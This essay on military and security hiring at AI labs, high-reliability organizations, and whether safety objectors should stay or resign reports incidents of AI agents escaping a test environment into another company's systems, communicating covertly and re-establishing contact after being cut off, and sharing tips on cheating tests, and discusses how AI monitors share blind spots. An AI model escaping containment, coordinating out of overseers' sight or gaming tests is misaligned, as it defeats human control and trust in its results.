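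Former officers and officials know how governments make decisions. They can tell a lab whom to call after a theft, how a military customer will really use a product, and how to rehearse for an emergency. Advocates also expect them to bring discipline. But a general may be no better than any other newcomer at judging whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer.

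An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the gap between security and alignment. OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Muncaster (2026), the agents had been exchanging messages through an internal software service since May. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident on 5 July and cleared the messages as a side effect, without knowing that the agents were using the service to communicate or why that mattered. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

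Better security would have helped, since the agents exploited ordinary software flaws to get out. But the responders also needed to recognize that the models were cooperating against the rules of the test. OpenAI attributed the incident to four kinds of misalignment, including agents adopting one another's goals. Brockman, writing for other organizations, presents it as a preview of what typical attackers will soon be able to do. Both lessons are reasonable, but people trained to expect outside attackers are more likely to learn only Brockman's.

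### Who came, and what brought them

Paul Nakasone, the retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about a year before the company's Pentagon contract. OpenAI said he would sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee and help protect the company's supercomputers, model weights and customer data. The company also hoped he would help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against attacks.

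A hacker had already stolen some of OpenAI's secrets, and the company was among several labs tightening their security, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The theft alone would explain why OpenAI appointed Nakasone, but its interest in defense work may also have played a part. In January 2024, it had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, according to Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). That change may have made the company more appealing to Nakasone, or OpenAI may have had future customers in mind when it appointed him.

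Nakasone was still on the board and the committee in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit. Nobody outside the committee knows whether Nakasone argued for those delays.

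Paul Christiano, who has the alignment expertise Nakasone lacks, joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he takes seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warns of a "meaningful risk" that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near future, and doubts that the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He will be better placed than Nakasone, a retired general, to question a claim that a model is aligned, though Nakasone will know more about how a foreign intelligence service might steal it.

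Dane Stuckey came to OpenAI from Palantir, the military data company, in October 2024. He became co-chief information security officer alongside Matt Knight, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Lazzaro connected his arrival with OpenAI's growing interest in military sales, though she acknowledged that it might be just another hire. In his announcement, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, Stuckey wrote of protecting users, developing safe AI and helping "democratic institutions" benefit from the technology. His mention of democratic institutions suggests that government work appealed to him. Still, a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a security chief whether or not it sells to the military.

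Other security people have given reasons for joining a lab that are unrelated to the military. Clint Gibler, who writes the security newsletter tl;dr sec, joined OpenAI in 2026. He said the company gave him a chance to eliminate whole classes of software flaws and raise security standards worldwide. A lab can also pay outsiders for security work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a private security firm, would use its models to test its defenses.

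Government business best explains why OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who was secretary of the Army until September 2026. He joined in November in a new position, "senior counselor for national security modernization". *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had left the Pentagon after months of tension with Hegseth. According to OpenAI, he will advise on national and cyber security, work with American allies, and help its staff understand what military and intelligence customers need. OpenAI would have had much less use for him without those customers, but his job is mainly to help governments adopt AI.

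Much the same is true of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced in August 2025, a month after the company's Pentagon contract. Its founding members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, both former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The council was set up to advise on government uses of AI and on partnerships. Testing models isn't the members' job, and advising a company part-time is a much smaller commitment than joining its staff.

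Anthropic's work with the NNSA itself has done more for safety, and it began earlier. Since April 2024 the agency's specialists have tested whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear knowledge. The partners later built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to tell a student's question about reactors from an attempt to design a weapon. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly in early tests. Anthropic couldn't easily have done this alone, because a private company doesn't know, and mostly isn't allowed to know, which details the government considers most dangerous.

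The NNSA partnership is the best evidence that security experts improve safety, but it started seven months before Anthropic's deal with Palantir and 15 months before its Pentagon contract. A lab can therefore get the government's help in making a model safer without first selling it to the armed forces, though that help may still depend on good relations with the government. It is unclear how Trump's February 2026 ban on Anthropic's technology affected the joint testing, but in that dispute, selling to the Pentagon may have put the partnership at risk.

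Some new hires get no press coverage. OpenAI's Pentagon contract created work for cleared engineers and safety researchers, but the company can fill such roles by getting clearances for current employees, in which case the contract brings in no new expertise.

### What OpenAI's security problems suggest

In October 2026, federal agents arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several former employees were not surprised. Five people said staff had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

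OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it stores its most sensitive work separately, and that the shared code doesn't include model weights. One source said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, now leads the effort.

This counts against the idea that hiring people like Nakasone and Stuckey makes a lab secure, since both had been at OpenAI for about two years by then. The worst lapses may have happened before they joined, and security might have been worse without them. But some of the staff who complained had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. If they were right, the company was unwilling to slow down, and hiring someone from Palantir or the Army doesn't fix that. OpenAI was able to move engineers to security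 work under a product executive once its leaders decided to.

### Discipline on carriers and submarines

Advocates of hiring from the military often have its safety record in mind. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that do very dangerous work with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time aboard US aircraft carriers and described one kind in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

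A carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Most of the sailors are young, and a large part of the crew changes every year. The researchers found that when operations were busiest, formal rank mattered less and decisions moved to whoever knew the job. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations without asking permission if they saw a danger. A superior might later question the decision, but would not punish the sailor for an honest mistake.

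Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organizations avoid disasters, retell the case of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the Navy commended the seaman at a formal ceremony for reporting the loss.

The Navy's nuclear reactors have a similar reputation. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the official investigators compared NASA with the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs. They praised the reactor program for encouraging people to share bad news and minority opinions, and for giving technical experts authority that did not depend on the fleet's schedule. They recommended that NASA set up its own independent technical authority.

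A former aircraft carrier officer could bring useful habits to a lab. But the military as a whole doesn't share the carriers' safety record, so the unit someone served in matters more than military service itself.

### Secrecy and accepted failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces that handled the weapons had strict discipline, constant training and several layers of safeguards. He still found many close calls, some of which the safeguards had helped cause.

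During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered pilots to take off. The pilots believed war had begun and ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his car's lights to stop them.

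Sagan also explained why such organizations learn less from their mistakes than they should. The causes of a near miss are often ambiguous, people who fear blame report it inaccurately, and secrecy prevents others who need the lesson from learning it. He thought strong military discipline could make this worse, because intensely loyal members can come to feel contempt for outside experts and want to protect the institution's reputation. The training that makes staff disciplined may therefore also make them more likely to conceal mistakes.

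In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a less deliberate failure to recognize danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to the joint's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analyzed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. They came to see damage that had once alarmed them as normal. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule influenced these judgments even when nobody mentioned it.

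Vaughan concluded that most of the managers had followed the rules, contrary to popular accounts that blamed rule-breaking. The warning signs were scattered among offices, and each level received a shorter and more confident summary than the one below. She called this "structural secrecy", and it would remain even if everyone were honest. The secrecy Sagan describes, by contrast, comes partly from classification and fear, which a lab could try to fix by protecting people who report errors.

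### What carries over to an AI lab

A lab can copy some of the carrier's practices without hiring anyone from the Navy. It can give every researcher the right to stop a training run, protect those who stop one needlessly, and publicly thank people who report their own errors. The carrier's constant retraining may be particularly relevant at Anthropic, where the median employee has reportedly worked for less than a year.

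Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Carrier crews have landed jets so many times that they know what a normal landing looks like. A lab's next model may behave in ways that nobody has seen, so its staff can't rely on experience to notice when something is wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and colleagues have also objected that carriers can stop flying in bad conditions during peacetime but may have to accept more danger in wartime. A lab racing its competitors is more like a carrier in wartime. AsiaOne reports that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

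Backup checks also work less well when they share a weakness. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of a model's bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. But if the second monitor also misses half of whatever gets past the first, together they miss 5 percent. Two sailors watching a landing from different places may make nearly unrelated mistakes, but two AI monitors built from the same model may share many of theirs, since a trick that fools one will often fool the other.

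OpenAI has also struggled to be open about errors. In 2026 its agents took over a little-used German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests, and the company did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents.

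That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026). The alleged offense was mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). A company has to be able to punish leaks, but colleagues who watch such a case may become more cautious about sharing evidence of a problem, even with people entitled to see it.

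Nothing connects either episode to OpenAI's military customers or to staff from intelligence agencies. Technology companies kept secrets and feared embarrassment long before generals joined their boards. The concern is that classified work adds to the reasons a company already has for secrecy.

The conflict is sharpest over access to information. The obvious remedy for OpenAI's shared code is to let staff see only what they need for their jobs, as an intelligence agency would. That hinders spies, but it also makes it harder for safety researchers to come across a worrying experiment in another team, and it scatters warning signs as Vaughan described. A lab could give its safety staff wider access than others and monitor how they use it. Someone with an intelligence background might design that system well if the lab asks for it.

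### Clearances, citizenship and publication

Classifying work also limits who can do safety research on it. Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance. The government can give a foreigner with rare and badly needed skills limited access to classified material, but not to top-secret material.

The citizenship requirement for security clearances excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Where someone went to college is an imperfect guide to citizenship, and many immigrants naturalize. But if an alignment team of 20 had the same mix, and only those with American first degrees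 were citizens, seven could apply for clearances and the other 13 could not examine how their own model behaves on a top-secret network.

Citizens may not want to apply for a clearance either. Investigators ask about foreign relatives, debts and drug use, and the process can take many months. People who receive the most sensitive access must agree to submit any writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it, for the rest of their lives. This is a serious commitment for a researcher who expects to return to a university.

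When only some members of a team have security clearances, the team has trouble learning from what those members find. If a cleared researcher discovers that a model invents evidence when it summarizes intercepted messages, she can't show the messages to her uncleared colleagues. She has to reproduce the fault with invented material, which may not work, or get officials to approve a description vague enough to release. Researchers at other labs, whose models may have the same fault, would probably learn nothing about it. DeepMind's tighter publishing rules already gave some researchers a reason to leave, and secrecy laws are much stricter than a company's review.

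Labs may be tempted to apply such rules more widely after the arrest at OpenAI, since Alfozan is a Saudi national. Screening everyone for ties to foreign governments makes sense. But a lab that excluded foreigners would lose far more researchers than spies, and its citizen employees could still leak. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency in 2013, was an American with a top-secret clearance.

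Defense work can also drive security staff away. René Mayrhofer, who was responsible for Android's security, resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement. A lab that takes on defense work to attract people like Stuckey may lose people like Mayrhofer, and no one has counted both the gains and the losses.

### The UK institute's change of name

Britain's AI Security Institute is a small test case for how a more military-sounding mission affects a safety organization. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to examine the most advanced models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

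The institute kept working on misaligned models after it changed its name. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, stayed on as chief scientist. In July 2025 the institute and its partners announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Security-minded people also gained influence. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director later that year, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

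These cases suggest that alignment researchers will work for an organization with "security" in its name and a director from an intelligence agency, if it lets them do alignment research. They don't show who stayed away. The institute does not appear to have published staff or applicant numbers by specialty from before and after the change. The people with the most reason to leave were those who studied bias, which Kyle had set aside.

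The change is also only loosely comparable to a Pentagon contract, because the institute tests models and advises ministers rather than selling AI to an army. A researcher who objects to helping with airstrikes could work there in good conscience. Its US counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano worked there both before and after the renaming.

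## Do objectors protect safety better by staying or by leaving?

A safety researcher who objects to a lab's military contract can resign, perhaps to join a body like Britain's AI Security Institute, or stay and try to change the contract. So far, staff who stayed have won more from their employers than staff who left. But those who stayed at Google got no binding limits on its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. People who left have achieved most by building up other organizations, which doesn't directly make their former lab's models safer.

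### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organization "exit" and trying to change it from inside "voice." He had wondered why the Nigerian railways didn't improve when their service was so bad that shippers sent peanuts hundreds of miles to the coast by truck. Hirschman concluded that competition from trucks had let the railways stay bad instead of forcing them to improve, because the customers most likely to make trouble for the managers had left and public money made up for the lost business.

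Managers listen to complaints partly because they fear that the person complaining will leave. But when leaving is very easy, the people who care most go first and few remain to complain. Complaining therefore works best when people can leave but have a reason, such as loyalty, to complain first. Well-known AI researchers can leave more easily than almost any other employees, though unvested stock and work visas make leaving harder for some.

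A threat to quit also works only if the departure would hurt the lab. Losing the leader of its flagship model would, but losing a safety researcher who keeps finding reasons to delay that model may let the lab ship it sooner. Safety researchers can therefore have little bargaining power even when they are very hard to replace, since their departure hurts the lab mainly through bad publicity and the doubts it raises among recruits, customers and lawmakers.

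Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave some organizations, because what the organization does still affects them after they quit. A researcher who quits DeepMind, for example, is as exposed as before to an accident with Gemini. Hirschman thought people in this position had good reason to resign in protest and fight from outside. But he also saw that people talk themselves out of resigning, because the worse the organization gets, the more its conscientious members feel they must stay to prevent something worse.

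His example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had been one of them, described an "effectiveness trap" in *The Atlantic* in 1968, in which officials kept quiet about the current decision to save their influence for a more important one later. Those who did speak up could become harmless. President Johnson reportedly greeted one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

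### Evaporative cooling

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described how departures can affect the people who stay. In evaporative cooling, the fastest particles escape first and take more than their share of the heat, so the rest get colder. Similarly, when a group's beliefs suffer a blow, the members with the most doubts leave first. The group's average belief is then stronger, even if nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members may also become more extreme without the doubters to restrain them.

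In a hypothetical safety team of 100 people, 20 would speak up against a rushed launch. If ten of those 20 resign over a military contract and the lab replaces them with people who would keep quiet, it loses half of its likely critics even though only a tenth of the team has left. This assumes that the people who quit over military work are the same people who would resist a launch. The dice experiments on immoral work make that plausible, but nobody has checked it at an AI lab.

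Yudkowsky's main example is now doubtful. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and two other psychologists described a small group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and supposedly became more fervent when none came. Thomas Kelly, who went through Festinger's unsealed papers, argued in 2025 that the group had soon given up its beliefs and that the researchers had interfered with it. Whether or not he is right, when doubters leave a group, believers make up a larger share of those who remain. But the claim that the remaining members become more extreme needs evidence, and this example now provides little support for it.

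East Germany is a better test of how exit affects voice. For decades, potential opponents of the regime left for the West, which weakened the opposition at home. But in 1989 a mass flight through Hungary helped set off the protests that brought the government down, and Hirschman later wrote that exit and voice had reinforced each other. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German districts and found that those with more emigration had more protest, up to a point beyond which they had less. If labs are at all similar, a few visible resignations might encourage the colleagues who stay to speak up, while an exodus would leave too few people to do so.

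Many safety-focused employees have already left OpenAI. The founders of Anthropic left around the end of 2020, and in August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had gone. Even after these departures, 96 employees signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's red lines in 2026, and alignment researchers still criticized the company under their own names. More people might have spoken up if those who left had stayed.

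### The case for a seat at the table

Demis Hassabis has made the fullest case for staying. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he wanted safeguards that would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. He later gave up on this idea and explained why to his biographer, in a passage of *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also thought that firm lines drawn years in advance would probably be in the wrong places. So he chose "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". Someone who stays can help decide a safety question when it comes up, and colleagues who have shared successes with him are more likely to listen.

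People disagreed about whether Google's 2018 principles would have ruled out Maven, which gives some support to the point about firm lines. Boaz Barak's view that OpenAI's deal should be judged largely by its safeguards depends on people staying to build them.

Turner replies that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, usually in private. That person also owns company stock, has friends among the other executives, and may think of himself as belonging there. Hassabis held such a position through the 2025 change of principles and the 2026 agreement, whose terms Turner considers close to the worst he could imagine. When employees say they are staying to steer the company, Turner asks, "What steering?" He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

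Andreas Kirsch independently reached much the same conclusion in *Trust is not Governance*, where he calls the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust. By his account, Google reportedly agreed to an independent ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind in 2014. The board met informally once, in 2015, and Google then effectively abandoned it. Google made its weapons pledge in 2018 and dropped it in 2025.

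This history also gives reason to doubt that a board would have solved the problem, since DeepMind had an ethics board that did nothing. Google could drop both the board and the weapons pledge without anyone else's consent. Turner seems to recognize this weakness, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

A senior position brings public influence. In July 2026, while still chief executive of DeepMind, Hassabis called for a US body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Few researchers who had just resigned could have drawn as much attention to that proposal. But the proposal covered the whole industry and did not limit what Google could sell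 to the Pentagon in the meantime.

Three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis may still be influential in his new roles. But an employee who had stayed because she trusted him now works in a lab run by Kavukcuoglu, and her trust doesn't automatically extend to him.

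Turner also argues that if people who made a public promise stay after the company crosses their clearest line, everyone who deals with them learns that they won't act and has less reason to believe their next promise. This is a real drawback, but resigning also uses up the threat, because someone who has left can't threaten to leave again. A threat to resign is most useful when others believe it and the person never has to carry it out.

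### What each side has obtained

The staff who stayed can point to three results. Google decided in 2018 not to renew the Maven contract, after thousands had protested and about 13 had resigned. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms in March 2026, when it was also under pressure from customers. The third result, which got much less attention, was Google's withdrawal on 11 February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the contest, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner reproduces, and withdrew after an internal ethics review, though it told the government that it lacked resources.

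The drone decision is the best evidence that objectors can have influence by staying. As far as the public record shows, nobody had to resign or start a petition, and the project was close to what the 2018 signers had pledged to avoid. The decision also helps explain why senior managers could sincerely tell Turner that Google would never accept the Pentagon's terms. A review can stop a contest openly about drone swarms much more easily than a contract for a general-purpose model.

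No resignation over the 2026 contracts is known to have changed them. OpenAI had already amended its terms when Caitlin Kalinowski left, and Google is not known to have changed its agreement after Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori resigned. But people who left have won other changes. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, although he expected to lose stock worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, which helped people who left later to speak about safety.

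Anthropic is the biggest gain anyone has made by leaving. Its founders could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because they ran the company, whereas an objector at Google had to persuade someone else to refuse. Whether this counts as a success for people who leave depends on what they objected to. Anthropic kept its two red lines, but it had also put its models on classified networks before any other frontier lab, and US forces used Claude to rank targets in Iran. Anthropic would not have suited someone who left OpenAI to get away from military work.

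Leaving also gives people more freedom to speak, though they may not use it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk openly about the dangers of AI, and in 2025 he said he was "very disappointed" that Google had reversed its position on military AI. But Turner complains that Hinton and other prominent outsiders were publicly silent when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Turner was then at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, to organize a response. Russell agreed on stage to push for a statement and promised to poll members, but Turner says neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

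Turner says that saving political capital might explain why these people avoided a public statement, but not why he couldn't get a private introduction to decision-makers at Google. That sounds a lot like Thomson's effectiveness trap, except that these people were outside the organization. This is only Turner's account, and some of them may have acted privately without telling him.

The same problem affects the record of those who stayed. An executive who talks a colleague out of a bad clause leaves no public trace, while anyone can see that a resignation did not stop a contract. Turner responds that private influence should at least show up in the final terms. At Google, the wording reporters have published shows little sign of it.

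### Ten researchers and three bonuses

If one resignation achieves little, objectors might threaten to leave together. Suppose a lab would drop a contract rather than lose eight of its ten most important researchers. All ten object to the contract, but each will resign only if at least seven of the others do, because a smaller group would lose their jobs without stopping the contract. If management believes the threat, it drops the contract and nobody has to leave.

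Now management offers three of the ten large bonuses to stay, and they accept. Each of the remaining seven could leave with at most six others, which is too few for any of them to go, so paying three people keeps all ten. Turner worried about this at Google and imagined bonuses of $15 million. Three such bonuses would cost $45 million, a small sum for a company of Google's size.

Doubt can break the coalition even if nobody takes the money. Let p be the probability a researcher gives to any one colleague keeping the promise to resign. If colleagues decide independently, the probability that at least seven of the other nine keep it is

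P = 36p⁷(1 − p)² + 9p⁸(1 − p) + p⁹

When p is 90 percent, P is about 95 percent, and a researcher can be fairly confident that enough colleagues will do the same. P drops to 74 percent when p is 80 percent, and to 46 percent when p is 70 percent. A rumor that some colleagues are negotiating bonuses could easily lower p that much. Each researcher also knows that the others have the same worry, which is a reason to trust them even less.

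The example leaves out the temptation to free-ride, which weakens real coalitions. A researcher might hope that eight others will take the risk, so that the contract is dropped and she keeps her job. A partial remedy is for each person to give a lawyer a signed resignation, to be delivered only when eight people have signed. This protects the first signers from acting alone, though management can still make offers to people after they sign.

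Joint threats do sometimes work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Microsoft had said it would hire them all, so they risked little by leaving. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. The signatures soon showed that almost everyone was taking part, and the board had no realistic way to buy people off. Staff who object to a Pentagon contract have none of these advantages. The episode also partly supports Hassabis's doubts about boards, since this one had the legal power to remove a chief executive but could not enforce its decision.

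Turner's solution was to rely only on Jeff Dean. He had asked several senior employees to support Dean, and they signaled that they would make the same demand if Dean did, but Turner expected Dean's influence to be enough. The plan could therefore survive other people backing out, but it would fail if Dean didn't make the demand, which Turner believes is what happened.

His broader claim, that a few hard-to-replace people matter more than a hundred ordinary resignations, is plausible when a lab is bargaining with its staff. A company can plan for the expense of replacing a hundred engineers, but losing the one person a major project depends on could delay it by months, and rivals would know why. Pentagon officials became more wary of Google after Dean and other researchers signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the Pentagon also paid attention to who was objecting.

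This is less encouraging for safety. The people with the most leverage are usually those who make models more capable, and few of them specialize in safety. A safety team that wants to influence a contract probably has to persuade someone like Dean, then hope he thinks the contract is worth a confrontation when he may also want computing power, staff or money for his own projects.

### Why staff have less leverage than in 2018

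In May 2026, Beatrice Nolan of Fortune asked why Google's staff could no longer mount the kind of resistance that had made the company give up Maven. The reasons were partly layoffs and the closing of internal mailing lists. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that tech workers never organized very well because companies had treated them so well. She also said that employers want to move money into AI and think it might even replace engineers. A current DeepMind researcher told Fortune that automation was already shrinking headcounts and making such resistance harder.

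Competition had also changed. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and remain on good terms with the government. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms for classified work, so Google could argue that it was only following other companies. Anthropic's blacklisting also showed executives that the government might punish a refusal. They now had to weigh their staff's anger against that of a government that was suing Google over its monopolies. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

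Secrecy may have mattered just as much, since many staff did not know about the deal. The DeepMind researcher had narrowed the aim to using "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency from the leadership.

The explanation about layoffs fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers, whose market value has risen sharply since 2018. These researchers could probably find another job within a week. If they have less influence over military contracts, the more likely reason is that the company has more to lose by refusing the contracts, or that the researchers haven't used their leverage.

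Employees also have to consider what happens to people who speak out. Liguori has described her colleagues' fear of retaliation, though Google says its rules prohibit it. Google's record is mixed. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people over sit-ins against its contract with Israel, according to the group that organized them. Kirsch, however, told a reporter that he was "speechless" at the Pentagon agreement, IBTimes UK reported, and stayed at DeepMind for about six more months. Google may treat occupying an executive's office differently from giving a reporter a critical quote. But Kirsch was a senior scientist with other options, so his example might not reassure a junior colleague on a work visa.

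The law offers whistleblowers limited protection. A 2025 California act bars frontier labs from retaliating against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a safety researcher who reported a lawful but reckless military use of a model would probably have to look for protection elsewhere.

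### A loss to one lab or to the whole field

A safety researcher who resigns is a loss to the lab but may keep working in the field. Turner became an independent alignment researcher after leaving DeepMind. Jan Leike left OpenAI and continued his safety work at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. But Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic intending to study poetry, and the field lost him for at least as long as he did that.

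These are individual cases, and nobody has published figures on where departing safety researchers go. According to Zeki's data, 60 percent of all technical staff leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Safety researchers might be more likely than other staff to choose nonprofits and government institutes, which do much of the safety work outside the labs, but the data can't confirm this.

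When an objector resigns, how much the lab loses depends on who replaces them. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that only about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. Labs can usually find capable junior applicants, but someone who can lead a research program and knows how a particular lab trains its models may take years to replace. If the lab hires the replacement from a nonprofit, the nonprofit then has a vacancy to fill, and the loss to safety research may end up at another organization several hires later. The replacement has also agreed to work for a military supplier, so the lab may gain someone equally skilled who is less inclined to object.

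Researchers who leave a lab can continue some kinds of safety research more easily than others. Any lab can use a published method for catching deceptive models, and Redwood Research developed its control methods even though it isn't a frontier lab. Other work requires access to unreleased models, their complete written reasoning and a lot of computing power. An outside researcher who wants to test the next Gemini for deception has to ask Google for access, and can't stop the launch if the results are worrying.

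Safety researchers who move between labs can increase the overall danger, even though they stay in the field. As a made-up example, suppose a lab's yearly chance of a serious accident is one divided by its number of safety researchers, so that each additional researcher reduces the risk by less than the one before. A lab with 20 safety researchers has a 5 percent chance of an accident, and a lab with 100 has a 1 percent chance. If five people move from the smaller team to the larger one, their old lab's risk rises to 6.7 percent, while their new lab's risk falls by only 0.05 points. The chance of an accident at one lab or the other rises from about 6 percent to 7.6 percent.

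An objector who thinks this way might stay at a lab because it is the less careful one, which is Hirschman's trap again. This reasoning holds only if the lab lets its safety researchers prevent accidents. If managers ignore their 20 safety researchers, losing five changes little, and those five could do more elsewhere. Before deciding, a researcher could ask when her team last delayed a release or changed how the lab trained a model.

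Leaving doesn't have to be permanent, either. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded a nonprofit research group, worked on testing advanced models for the US government, and returned in 2026 to sit on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. He now has formal authority over the company's models that he did not have when he led its alignment team. His return took more than five years, though, and very few people who resign will be invited back to a role like this.
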